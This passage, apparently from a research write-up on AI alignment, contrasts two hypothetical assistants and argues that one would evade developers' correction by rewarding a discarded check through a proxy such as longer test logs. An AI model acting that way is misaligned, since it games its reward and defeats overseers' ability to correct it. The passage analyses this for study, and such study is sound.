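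The two assistants should respond differently to correction. If the developers explained that the extra check was useless and told the assistant to stop rewarding it, the second assistant should comply. The first would have a reason to find another way to reward it, such as giving higher marks to longer test logs. None of the experiments above tested for this difference.
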